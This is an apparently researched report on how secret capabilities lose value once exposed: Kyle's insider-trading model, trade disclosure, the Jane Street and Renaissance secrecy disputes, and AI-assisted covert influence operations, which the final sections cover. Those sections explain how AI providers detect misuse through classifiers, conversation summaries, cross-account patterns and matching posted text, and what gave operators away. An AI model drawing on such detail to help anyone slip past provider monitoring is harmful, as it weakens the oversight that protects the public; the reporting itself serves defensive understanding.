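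### One informed trader with one chance to trade

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader who does consider this. The informed trader knows an asset's future value, v, and orders x shares. Noise traders order u shares for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. Market makers, who set the price and take the other side of every order, see only the total, y = x + u.

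Everyone except the informed trader initially expects the asset's value, v, to be p₀. The variance of v around p₀ is Σ₀, so √Σ₀ is the typical size of the market's error. Noise orders, u, average zero and have a standard deviation of σu. Both v and u are normally distributed and independent of each other. Competition forces market makers to set the price at their best estimate of v, given the total order, so they break even on average.

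Suppose the price rises in proportion to the total order:

p = p₀ + λy

The informed trader can't predict u, so the expected profit from ordering x shares is (v − p₀ − λx)x. Each extra share earns the gap between value and price but narrows that gap for all the other shares. Profit is highest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The trader therefore buys β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar of mispricing and closes half the gap on average.

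Market makers know that the trader follows this rule, though they don't know v. The best λ for them is the covariance of value and total orders, divided by the variance of total orders:

λ = βΣ₀/(β²Σ₀ + σu²)

Solving the two equations together gives:

- β = σu/√Σ₀
- λ = √Σ₀/(2σu)
- expected profit = σu√Σ₀/2

With this β, the informed trader's orders have a variance of β²Σ₀ = σu², the same as the variance of the noise orders. Half the variation in total orders is therefore information, so the price removes half of the market's uncertainty, lowering the variance from Σ₀ to Σ₀/2.

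If noise trading doubled, the informed trader would double both their order and their profit, and the price would reveal exactly as much as before. Noise trading hides the informed trader's orders, much as luck at sea provided cover for the Allies. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that someone with inside information can make more money in a widely held, frequently traded stock, at least until the authorities catch them.

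### A worked example

Suppose the market's typical error is $10 and the standard deviation of noise orders is 100,000 shares. The formulas give a β of 10,000 shares per dollar and a λ of $5 per 100,000 shares. A trader who knows the asset is worth $10 more than the market's estimate buys 100,000 shares, which moves the price by $5 on average. The remaining $5 a share gives an expected profit of $500,000.

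Ordering either 50,000 or 150,000 shares would earn $375,000 on average. Ordering 200,000 would earn nothing, because the trader's own buying would push the price up by the full $10.

The informed trader's profit on any one occasion depends on luck. If noise traders sell 100,000 shares, their orders cancel out the informed trader's, the price doesn't move and the informed trader makes $1 million. If they buy 100,000, the price rises by $10 and the informed trader makes nothing.

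Kyle's trader pays for exposure immediately, through a worse price, and in proportion to the size of the order, while the holder of a hacking tool has to guess the odds of exposure. This makes it much easier for the trader to calculate how much to hold back, although a real trader still has to estimate λ.

### Trading little by little

An informed trader would rarely be limited to a single order. When trading is continuous in Kyle's model, the expected profit doubles to σu√Σ₀, or $1 million in the example if noise orders over the whole session still have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. λ also doubles, to $10 per 100,000 shares, and stays constant. The market's uncertainty falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at the end of the session, when the price reflects everything the trader knew.

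According to Kyle's equations, the extra profit comes from responding to noise traders. A trader whose information is worth $10 a share still buys 100,000 shares on average, but spreads the purchases evenly while the price drifts up by $10. These purchases earn an average of $5 a share, or $500,000. The trader earns the other $500,000 by buying more when noise traders push the price down and buying less, or selling, when they push it up.

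The informed trader accounts for a small part of the trading volume but still determines the final price. Noise traders' orders tend to cancel out over time, while the informed trader's orders keep pushing the price towards v.

Kyle's trader uses up the whole secret because it becomes worthless when the session ends, just as a forecast of a company's profits becomes worthless when the company announces them. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the secret's persistence drops to zero on a known date.

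An AI forecasting system would keep producing new information. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which an insider learns something new every period. As trading becomes more frequent, the insider reveals each piece of information faster, until the price reflects nearly everything the insider knows. The insider trades quickly because information goes stale and because, in this model, trading slowly doesn't reduce the effect of orders on the price. But Vives also describes a model by Back and Pedersen in which an insider starts with some private information, receives more over time, and still reveals it gradually. A steady supply of forecasts is therefore not always a reason to trade quickly.

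### When several traders know the same thing

Kyle's trader can afford to be patient because nobody else has the information. If several traders all know v, each of them considers only how an order affects its own profit, so together they trade more than a single trader would. Solving the one-period model again for several traders, with the numbers from the worked example, gives these averages:

| Traders who know v | Share of uncertainty removed | Combined profit | Profit for each |
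|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $471,000 | $236,000 |
| 5 | 83% | $373,000 | $75,000 |
| 10 | 91% | $287,000 | $29,000 |

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that competing traders with the same private information reveal most of it very quickly, because a trader who waits leaves the profit to the others. They reveal it faster when trading is more frequent, and as the time between rounds of trading shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

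A hacking tool may still work for its owner after someone copies it. But if a trading firm's forecasting model leaks to one competitor, the firm loses about half its profit in the one-period model of trading, and could lose nearly all of it in a market with continuous trading. The firm might lose as much without a leak if a rival trained a similar model on similar data and got the same forecasts.

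Competition has a different effect when traders have different information. Vives describes simulations by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader learns about the others' information by watching orders. An aggressive trader would then reveal more to competitors than to market makers, so traders hold back and wait for someone else to go first. Prices reveal less when the traders' information has less in common.

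The informed trader in Kyle's model cares only about average profit. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, find that an informed trader who dislikes risk trades quickly even with no informed rivals, because the price may move unpredictably while it waits.

### When traders must disclose what they did

In Kyle's model, nobody else sees the informed trader's own orders, but in real markets company insiders and large shareholders often have to report theirs. If Kyle's trader reported an order of 100,000 shares, anyone could divide it by β and learn that the asset was worth exactly $10 more.

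In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) work out how an informed trader should act if it has to disclose each order before the next round. It should add a random number of shares, positive or negative, to every order except the last, so that others can't infer its information from the disclosed orders.

According to the formulas in Vives's account, the random part makes up (T − t)/(T − t + 1) of the variance of the trader's order in round t of T. With ten rounds, that share is 90% in the first, 50% in the ninth and zero in the tenth. If the trader knows that the asset is worth $10 more than its price, they would still sell in the first round about 37% of the time.

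The disguise protects only part of the profit. With the same total noise trading, the formulas give an expected profit of $500,000 over the session for any number of rounds, compared with the $1 million from continuous trading without disclosure. Prices also become accurate sooner.

Without disclosure, the trader has no reason to randomise its orders. Noise traders already hide them, so adding randomness would only move each order away from its best size. In these models, disguising an output is worthwhile only if someone can examine that output separately.

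Disclosure can also help an insider who has no private information. Vives describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which such an insider buys shares, waits for the disclosure to push the price up, and then sells to people who assumed the purchase meant good news.

*Kyle Meets Friedman*, a 2025 conference paper, models an investor who keeps receiving private information and discloses trades, which is closer to a hedge fund's situation. The investor reveals information twice, first by moving the price and then by reporting the size of the trade.

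### Information and its source

Prices in Kyle's model reveal information about what an asset is worth, but not how the trader got that information. The price rises by the same $5 on average whether the trader bribed an employee, counted cars in satellite photographs or asked an AI model. A trading firm can therefore use up the value of one forecast and still keep secret the method that will produce the next one. NSO had less protection, because anyone who captured an attack could study the method.

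People who see more than the price could still work out the method. A broker or employee with access to a firm's individual orders could compare them with the data available at the time and try to infer the rule behind them, much as a developer uses distillation to copy a rival's model. Other researchers might also find the same pattern in public data without knowing anyone was using it.

Kyle assumes that market makers already know an informed trader exists and how valuable its information tends to be. They might not know either about a private AI capability, and his equations can be used to calculate what that secrecy is worth. Suppose market makers in the worked example think the informed trader's news is typically worth $5 a share when it is really worth $10. They set λ at $2.50 per 100,000 shares instead of $5. A trader with news worth $10 then buys 200,000 shares, moves the price by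 $5 and expects to make $1 million, twice as much as if market makers had judged the news correctly.

Market makers could notice the trader's advantage because the standard deviation of total orders would be about 224,000 shares instead of the 141,000 they expected, and because they would lose an average of $750,000 each time instead of breaking even. They could protect themselves by raising λ, without learning who was responsible or how that trader made its forecasts. A firm that wanted to keep even the existence of its advantage secret would have to trade less than the amount that maximizes its short-run profit.

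Vives describes a related model by Chakraborty and Yilmaz, in which the market doesn't know whether an insider is present. If many trading rounds remain before the information becomes public, an insider may sometimes trade against their own information, accepting a loss to make later orders harder to interpret.

### Activists who buy when markets are busy

Researchers can rarely test these models directly, because they don't know which traders were informed. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, found a group whose trades later became public. American law requires investors to file a Schedule 13D report after buying more than 5% of a company whose management they want to influence. During the study period, investors had ten days to file. The report lists every trade they made in the previous 60 days.

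These activist investors know something valuable, often just that they plan to intervene. Collin-Dufresne and Fos collected 1,725 reports from 2001 to 2010. From ten days before the report to one day after, the company's shares rose about 6% more than the market. The average activist gained $1.13 million on a stake of $30 million.

Economists often estimate λ, the effect of orders on prices, from market data and treat a high value as a sign that informed traders are active. But on days when activists bought shares, the estimate was almost 30% lower than average. Another standard measure of how hard a stock is to trade fell by more than 45%.

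The activists did move prices. In the published version of the research, which covers 3,126 reports from 1994 to 2010, shares beat the market by an average of 0.64% on days when activists traded and trailed it by 0.04% on other days, according to a summary by Jadhav (2016). Before crossing the 5% threshold, activists accounted for about a quarter of daily trading volume, so the usual measures failed to detect some very large buyers.

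In a summary of the research, Fos gives two possible reasons. Activists may choose to buy when others are trading heavily. In Kyle's formula, λ is inversely proportional to noise trading, so a 30% fall in λ would require about 43% more of it if the private information stayed the same. Activists also use limit orders extensively, which offer to buy at a stated price and wait for a seller. Kyle's trader uses only market orders, which go through at whatever price the market maker sets.

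These findings support Kyle's idea that informed traders hide among uninformed ones, but count against his assumption that the amount of noise trading never changes. A trader who can wait for a busy day can hide better than his model allows. An outsider watching for an unusually high λ would have thought these stocks were safer than normal just when informed traders were trading them.

The sample probably favours buyers who stayed hidden, since an investor whose buying pushed the price up too quickly might have stopped before reaching 5% and never filed a report. Activists also have weeks to act, and Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the usual measures may be better at detecting traders whose information will soon expire. Illegal insider trading, which tends to be rushed, provides some evidence against this. Collin-Dufresne and Fos cite Cornell and Sirri's study of the 1982 bid by the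 brewer Anheuser-Busch for the baking company Campbell Taggart. The study used court records to identify the insiders' trades and found that the stock again became easier to trade while the insiders were active.

### What happens when the method becomes public

Finance researchers regularly publish methods for predicting which stocks will do well, so it is possible to measure how much a method earns once it is public. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 predictors, such as a company's size or recent share price gains, from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

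The average return was 0.582% a month in the data that the original researchers used. Compared with that average, returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of those data and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

The first fall is an upper limit on how much of the original return could have been a statistical accident, because an accidental pattern should disappear in new data. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from its publication. The true effect could be larger, since some traders probably read early drafts.

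McLean and Pontiff found that returns still fell by 53% after publication when they adjusted for changes that could have lowered returns for all the predictors at the same time, such as cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds. Trading in the relevant stocks also increased, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, bet more heavily against the stocks that each predictor marked as overpriced.

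Investors took time to react. Returns in the first two years after publication were about the same as shortly before it. They were lowest in the third and fourth years, at 0.41 and 0.43 points below their original level, though these yearly estimates are less precise than the overall average. The data end in 2013, and AI systems that can read and test a new paper within hours may have shortened the delay since then.

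Exposure reduced returns less when the method was expensive for others to use. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on small or thinly traded stocks, or on stocks whose prices moved unpredictably for company-specific reasons. A secret method for trading shares in the largest companies would probably lose more of its value if it leaked, because rivals could copy it cheaply and on a large scale.

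The 97 predictors are an imperfect guide to what a firm would lose, because academics found them in public data and some traders may already have been using them. Part of the profit could therefore have disappeared before publication. But after publication, the average predictor's return was still a little over half of what it had been just before, even though anyone could now read how the predictor worked.

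## Jane Street and Renaissance, two firms with secret strategies

Trading firms, unlike academics, rarely publish a method that works. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, kept a very profitable strategy secret until it sued two former employees in 2024. Renaissance Technologies has kept the methods of its Medallion fund largely secret since 1988, though the fund's returns are famous.

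### The strategy and the people who knew it

Jane Street's strategy involved options, which give their owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price. A call gains value when the market price rises, and a put gains value when it falls.

According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm began studying the market in 2018 and found a pattern so surprising that colleagues doubted it. In 2023 the firm risked money on experimental trades to test whether the pattern was real, and used machine learning to refine its trading rules. The team grew from five people to about 25, and profits multiplied in the second half of that year.

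Jane Street restricted access to its data and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement, but it did not usually stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. Doug Schadewald, one of the two traders it later sued, had worried about leaks himself. He allegedly suggested hiding the strategy's profits even within the firm by removing them from its internal accounts, because such large numbers might attract attention.

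Schadewald left in February 2024 for Millennium Management, a large hedge fund, and his colleague Daniel Spottiswood soon followed. Jane Street says that its profits from the strategy fell within days of Schadewald's arrival at Millennium, and that a new participant began placing orders that mirrored its own. It argued that outsiders saw too little of the market to identify and copy the strategy, and concluded that the two traders had taken it with them.

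### What came out in court

Jane Street sued on April 12, 2024, and blacked out most details of the strategy in its complaint. A week later, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), a hearing accidentally revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion. Claims Journal (2024) reports that it made this profit in 2023 alone.

The evidence that Millennium had copied the strategy was mostly indirect. Jane Street's profits had dropped by half, and the firm said only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. In BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald replies that he and Spottiswood could not have cost the firm more than $150 million between February and March, since they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. These figures are hard to reconcile with simple copying, because in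 Kyle's one-period model a second trader with the same information earns almost as much as the first one loses. Fierce competition can destroy profits for both sides, but the gap between the loss and the gain is still very large.

The defendants later said that Jane Street's India options team had record results after the two traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). Either the drop had another cause, or it was temporary and profits would otherwise have been even higher.

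The two traders also denied that there was a secret to steal, saying the business relied on their own experience. The judge, Paul Engelmayer, was sceptical at first and told Jane Street to specify its secrets by May 23. The firm could initially restrict that filing to the court and outside lawyers, but Engelmayer later ordered it to give its former traders a detailed account. The parties settled on undisclosed terms in December 2024, while exchanging evidence that could have revealed more about both firms at trial.

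The method stayed mostly hidden, but the public now knew who had the strategy, where it worked and how much it earned. This attracted attention in India, where many small investors were losing heavily on options.

### What the Indian regulator alleges

The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the findings of the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). SEBI says it began examining Jane Street's trades because of press reports about the Millennium lawsuit in April 2024. In February 2025 it had the exchange warn the firm against certain trading patterns. On July 3 it barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains.

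The order concerns options on stock indexes, mainly Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. On the days these options expire, trading in them far exceeds trading in the underlying shares. SEBI calculates that it was 353 times as large on January 17, 2024. A firm could therefore spend a fairly small amount moving the share prices and make much more from options on the index.

SEBI says that on the morning of January 17, Jane Street bought about $510 million of bank shares and futures, which are contracts to trade shares at a later date. The firm accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in nearly every bank share it bought. According to SEBI, these purchases supported the index, making calls more expensive and puts cheaper. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, betting that the index would fall. This bet was 7.3 times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. From 11:49 it sold nearly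 all of these shares and futures. The index fell, and the firm made about $86 million on the options.

SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. It says that on six more days, Jane Street traded heavily near the close to push the index's final value in a direction that favoured its options. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the warning. On the 18 flagged days before April 2025, the firm made about $525 million from Bank Nifty options and lost about $24 million on the underlying shares and futures.

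SEBI's measure of price impact doesn't show how far Jane Street moved the market. SEBI took the price change between each Jane Street trade and the trade before it, then added up these changes. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, the total was 1,653 rupees. For the whole index it was more than 49,000 points, although the index had opened at about 46,600. Jane Street can't have doubled the index in a morning. The totals are so high because a price that jumps with one trade often falls back with the next. They do show that Jane Street was often willing to pay more than the latest price.

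SEBI also picked most of the days in its sample from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, so the sample can't show how often similar trading lost money.

### Arbitrage or manipulation

Jane Street told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage", according to Business Standard. Index arbitrage means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike price amounts to agreeing to sell the index at that price. If options imply a higher index level than the bank shares do, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and profit when the two prices meet. The trader has to sell the shares by the time the options expire, so selling them in the afternoon isn't suspicious in itself.

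Arbitrage could explain the direction of Jane Street's trades on January 17 but not their size. An arbitrageur normally buys and sells similar amounts, and Jane Street's options position was 7.3 times as large as its position in shares and futures, so arbitrage would account for only a small part of it. The rest was a bet that the index would fall, which is legal unless the firm also manipulated the index to make the bet profitable.

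Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that stocks in the index had risen when the firm sold them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says that surveillance reports by the exchange and by SEBI's own staff in late 2024 covered much of the same period and found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* found that market makers sided with SEBI and bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation, while most people wanted more details.

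Nobody has yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market. The firm deposited the money, which lifted the trading ban, but by October 2026 it had not resumed trading in India. Its appeal concerns access to documents, including records of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI told the tribunal that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing the appeal on October 21 and reserved its decision.

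### What gave the strategy away

The public learned that Jane Street's strategy existed, and what it was worth, from the lawsuit rather than from prices. The exchange had records of the firm's trades all along, but SEBI says it began examining them only after reading about the lawsuit. SEBI then published minute-by-minute details of some of the firm's trades. The departing traders may also have told one competitor how the strategy worked, though they deny it.

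SEBI might have found the trades anyway. In December 2024 it noticed unusual price swings on expiry days and saw that a few firms were taking by far the largest risks. Jane Street's lawyer says a complaint also prompted SEBI to set up a new team that month.

The trades that SEBI calls manipulation may not be the strategy that Jane Street sued over. The 18 days that SEBI investigated, all before April 2025, produced only about a tenth of the firm's profits from index options since January 2023, and SEBI has yet to investigate the rest. But the lawsuit put all of the firm's Indian business at risk. Fortune (2025) reports that Jane Street's trading gains there were $4.3 billion in just over two years, or roughly $160 million a month. The firm sued over an alleged loss of about $150 million and ended up out of a market where it had been making about that much every month. It could hardly have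 predicted this, and doing nothing would also have been costly if Millennium had copied the strategy. Apple faced a similar choice when it dropped its case against NSO.

### How Medallion stayed secret

The mathematician James Simons, a former codebreaker, founded Renaissance in 1982 and launched its Medallion fund six years later. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Outsiders know the fund's general method, which is to have computers look for short-lived statistical patterns in prices and place huge numbers of small bets on them. But they don't know which patterns the fund uses now or how it combines them.

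Each bet reveals very little. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later helped run Renaissance, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If the bets were independent and equal in size, an observer would have to see about 18,000 of them to be fairly sure that this record wasn't luck, and would still not know how the firm achieved it.

Renaissance also limits the fund's size. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had bought out the remaining ones by 2005, so the fund now belongs almost entirely to current and former staff. Renaissance also pays out most of the profits, which kept the fund at around $10 billion for much of the 2010s. At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $270 billion in ten years, but the cap cost Renaissance much less than that growth because larger orders would have lowered the fund's returns.

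Price impact was probably the main reason for the cap, but the cap also helps with secrecy. A fund that doesn't need outside money has no reason to explain its methods to investors. The funds Renaissance runs for outsiders trade differently and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while one of these funds lost about a fifth of its value.

Renaissance's staff sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, and they can invest in Medallion, which gives them a strong reason to stay. The firm still had a dispute much like Jane Street's. Two researchers, Alexey Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, left for the same hedge fund, Millennium, and Renaissance sued in 2003. Zuckerman reports that Millennium eventually agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million. Medallion kept earning very high returns.

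A tax dispute revealed more about the fund's finances than about its methods. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee reported that Renaissance had traded through accounts held by banks and bought options on the accounts' profits. By keeping each option for more than a year, Renaissance could treat gains from very short-term trades as long-term gains, which are taxed at a lower rate. The subcommittee estimated that the arrangement had saved more than $6 billion in tax. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that current and former executives and other investors would pay as much as $7 billion to settle the dispute.

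### Size relative to the market

Medallion shows that a method can stay secret for decades after everyone knows it works, provided its owner limits the money invested in it. Secrecy depends less on total profit than on the owner's share of any one market. Medallion has made more money than Jane Street did in India, but it spreads its trades across thousands of securities. Jane Street earned billions from one country's options market and was at times the largest buyer of the shares in the index, so its trades were easy to pick out once SEBI looked.

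Medallion's example is also subject to survivorship bias. The fund is famous because it lasted, while funds that took similar precautions and still lost their edge attract little attention. Its success shows that long secrecy is possible, but not how likely it is.

Employees of AI developers also have private knowledge that they could trade on. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as product launches. The employee used ordinary inside information rather than a forecast from an unreleased model. Trading on such a forecast would be harder to detect, because the trades would look like those of any other well-informed investor. If the model used only public data, the developer itself could usually trade on the forecast legally in the United States, so regulators would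 have less reason to investigate.

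## Covert influence operations run on commercial AI models

An influence operation's posts and articles have to reach the people its operators want to persuade, so it can't be as discreet as a trading firm that profits from a private forecast without disclosing it.

AI-written propaganda can persuade readers. In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, about a quarter of people who had read no propaganda agreed with its claims, compared with 43% of those who read AI-written propaganda and 47% of those who read human-written propaganda. Agreement reached nearly 53% when people edited the AI's instructions and threw out articles that missed the point. The experiment did not test whether a real operation could find readers, because the researchers supplied them.

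Operators usually look for readers on large social media platforms, which try to detect them. One example is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that publishes fake news sites. CyberScoop reports that Meta called it the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation since 2017, but had not seen real users do much to spread its sites.

A platform can see when someone created an account and often where they manage it from. Outside researchers see only what is public, but they can compare posts across many platforms. The company that supplies the AI sees the operators' instructions to the model, sometimes before they have posted anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it may catch an operation while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Once the content goes live, Anthropic can no longer follow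 the operation directly and has to rely on public evidence and other companies' data.

### How AI providers find operations

Providers begin by monitoring activity on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the use of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm, and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can find patterns. Google also uses classifiers on its Gemini models and disables malicious accounts.

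Patterns across accounts can reveal an operator who keeps opening new ones. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to write false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. His software, called "fake_news_3.py", always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. After banning the accounts, Anthropic built detectors for this behaviour because it expected the operation to return.

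Investigators also search the internet for text their model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who generated seven tweets with one request. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The accounts had no declared connection, but the matching text linked them to one ChatGPT user.

Companies also share tips. Meta gave OpenAI a lead about a Russian operation in Africa, and OpenAI warned Anthropic about a Kenyan operator who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban and was also using Claude.

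Some operators give themselves away by telling the AI too much. Iranian users hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise where an internet connection comes from, but named their employers in conversations with Claude. Operators can have a sentence translated without revealing its purpose, but they have to describe the operation to get help with planning, staffing and progress reports.

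### Influence for hire

Straight Arrow News (2024) reports that by October 2024 OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 attempts to use its models to influence elections. These included an Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments about the US election, and accounts in Rwanda that posted election comments on X. Meta reported in 2024 on 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts linked to the Israeli company STOIC, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

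In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold influence to clients in several countries. The business used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook, each with a consistent political identity. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts and mostly promoted moderate views. None of their posts went viral, but the operator wanted long-term relationships. Anthropic thought the messages looked like the work of state-backed campaigns but could not identify the clients.

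Google's public reports focus more on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes attackers using AI for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware. Security Affairs notes that Google also found groups using generative AI to run information operations.

### The Breakout Scale

To compare operations, OpenAI and Anthropic use a scale that the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), published by the American think tank Brookings. It has six categories:

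1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Researchers can apply the Breakout Scale using public evidence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that they don't have to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that Nimmo is now an investigator at OpenAI. He invented the scale, and OpenAI is one of the companies that use it to grade operations.

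The table shows operations that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. Anthropic found the top six. The rest come from OpenAI's February report and two later ones, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

| Operation | Who ran it | Size | Category and audience | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
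| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A Russian group linked to foreign intelligence | Daily material for one radio station | 4; FM broadcasts and local news sites | Tip from investigative researchers |
| Fake local news aimed at six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; clients unknown | About 70 sites, over 300 X accounts, 8,913 articles | 2; little engagement | Near-identical articles and shared hosting |
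| Election manipulation in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2; no sign of spread to real communities | Anthropic's detection systems |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake accounts | 3; several platforms | Anthropic's investigation |
| Iranian "soft war" | Three state propaganda bodies | Paid promotion on over 100 channels | 3; channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | Anthropic's investigation and users' own statements |
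| Praise for a Kenyan minister | Unknown | Batches of 50 tweets | 1; no real audience found | Tip from OpenAI |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Unknown client; one operator was for hire | Six Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Low 4; few reactions, but regional news sites ran articles | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Probably Russian; sponsor unknown | One ChatGPT account and several Facebook pages | Low 4; African news sites ran articles | Tip from Meta |
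| Rybar, a pro-Russian media network | Rybar | Main Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3; one tweet had over 150,000 views | Not stated |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia; sponsor unknown | A website and about a dozen Telegram channels | Low 3; typically 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel | AI-written posts that led to the rest |
| Attacks on US data centres and tariffs | Chinese operators, some probably working for provincial governments | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | 1; little or no engagement | Not stated |

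None of these operations scored above Category 4. But the scale measures how far content spreads, which can differ from how many people see it. The operation defending the alleged cult leader scored higher than Rybar because regional news sites published some of its articles, even though its posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

The companies may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms. This rating fits Nimmo's definition poorly, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

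The Category 4 operations reached that level through established news outlets rather than fake accounts. The articles in Africa often appeared under the name Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Using a false author made it easier to pass off Russian propaganda as independent analysis, but it also meant that investigators could check his biography.

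The International Burke Institute used a more elaborate disguise, claiming to be a group of experts based in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The institute also published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* points out that AI helped the operators avoid the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. They were less careful in the parts they produced without ChatGPT, where one article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators had registered the website in February 2025, so the disguise lasted about 18 months.

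An operation can also do harm without a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works best for operations that try to go viral. The UAE operation wrote testimony for two speakers at the United Nations Human Rights Council, where a few diplomats could matter more than thousands of social media users. In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then to impersonate him in conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. Anthropic rated that operation Category 2.

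### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Most threat reports can't show how much AI helped an influence operation, because they don't compare the operation before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda*, by Wack and colleagues (2025), makes this comparison for DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023.

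The study examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the operators doubled their output and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues then compared articles from the two periods in a survey experiment and found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

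This is good evidence that AI let the operators publish more without making each article less convincing. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, since the operators could have changed their budget, staff or aims at the same time. The study also covers only one site. Because the experiment gave participants articles to read, it can't show how many people found the site on their own. Doubling the number of articles would double their influence only if each one attracted as many readers as before.

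### What the GoLaxy documents prove

GoLaxy is a Chinese company that publicly offers to gather data and analyse public opinion. Vanderbilt University researchers obtained 399 pages of its internal documents and revealed them in August 2025. According to a New York Times article archived by the AI Incident Database, the company privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government with a technology called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

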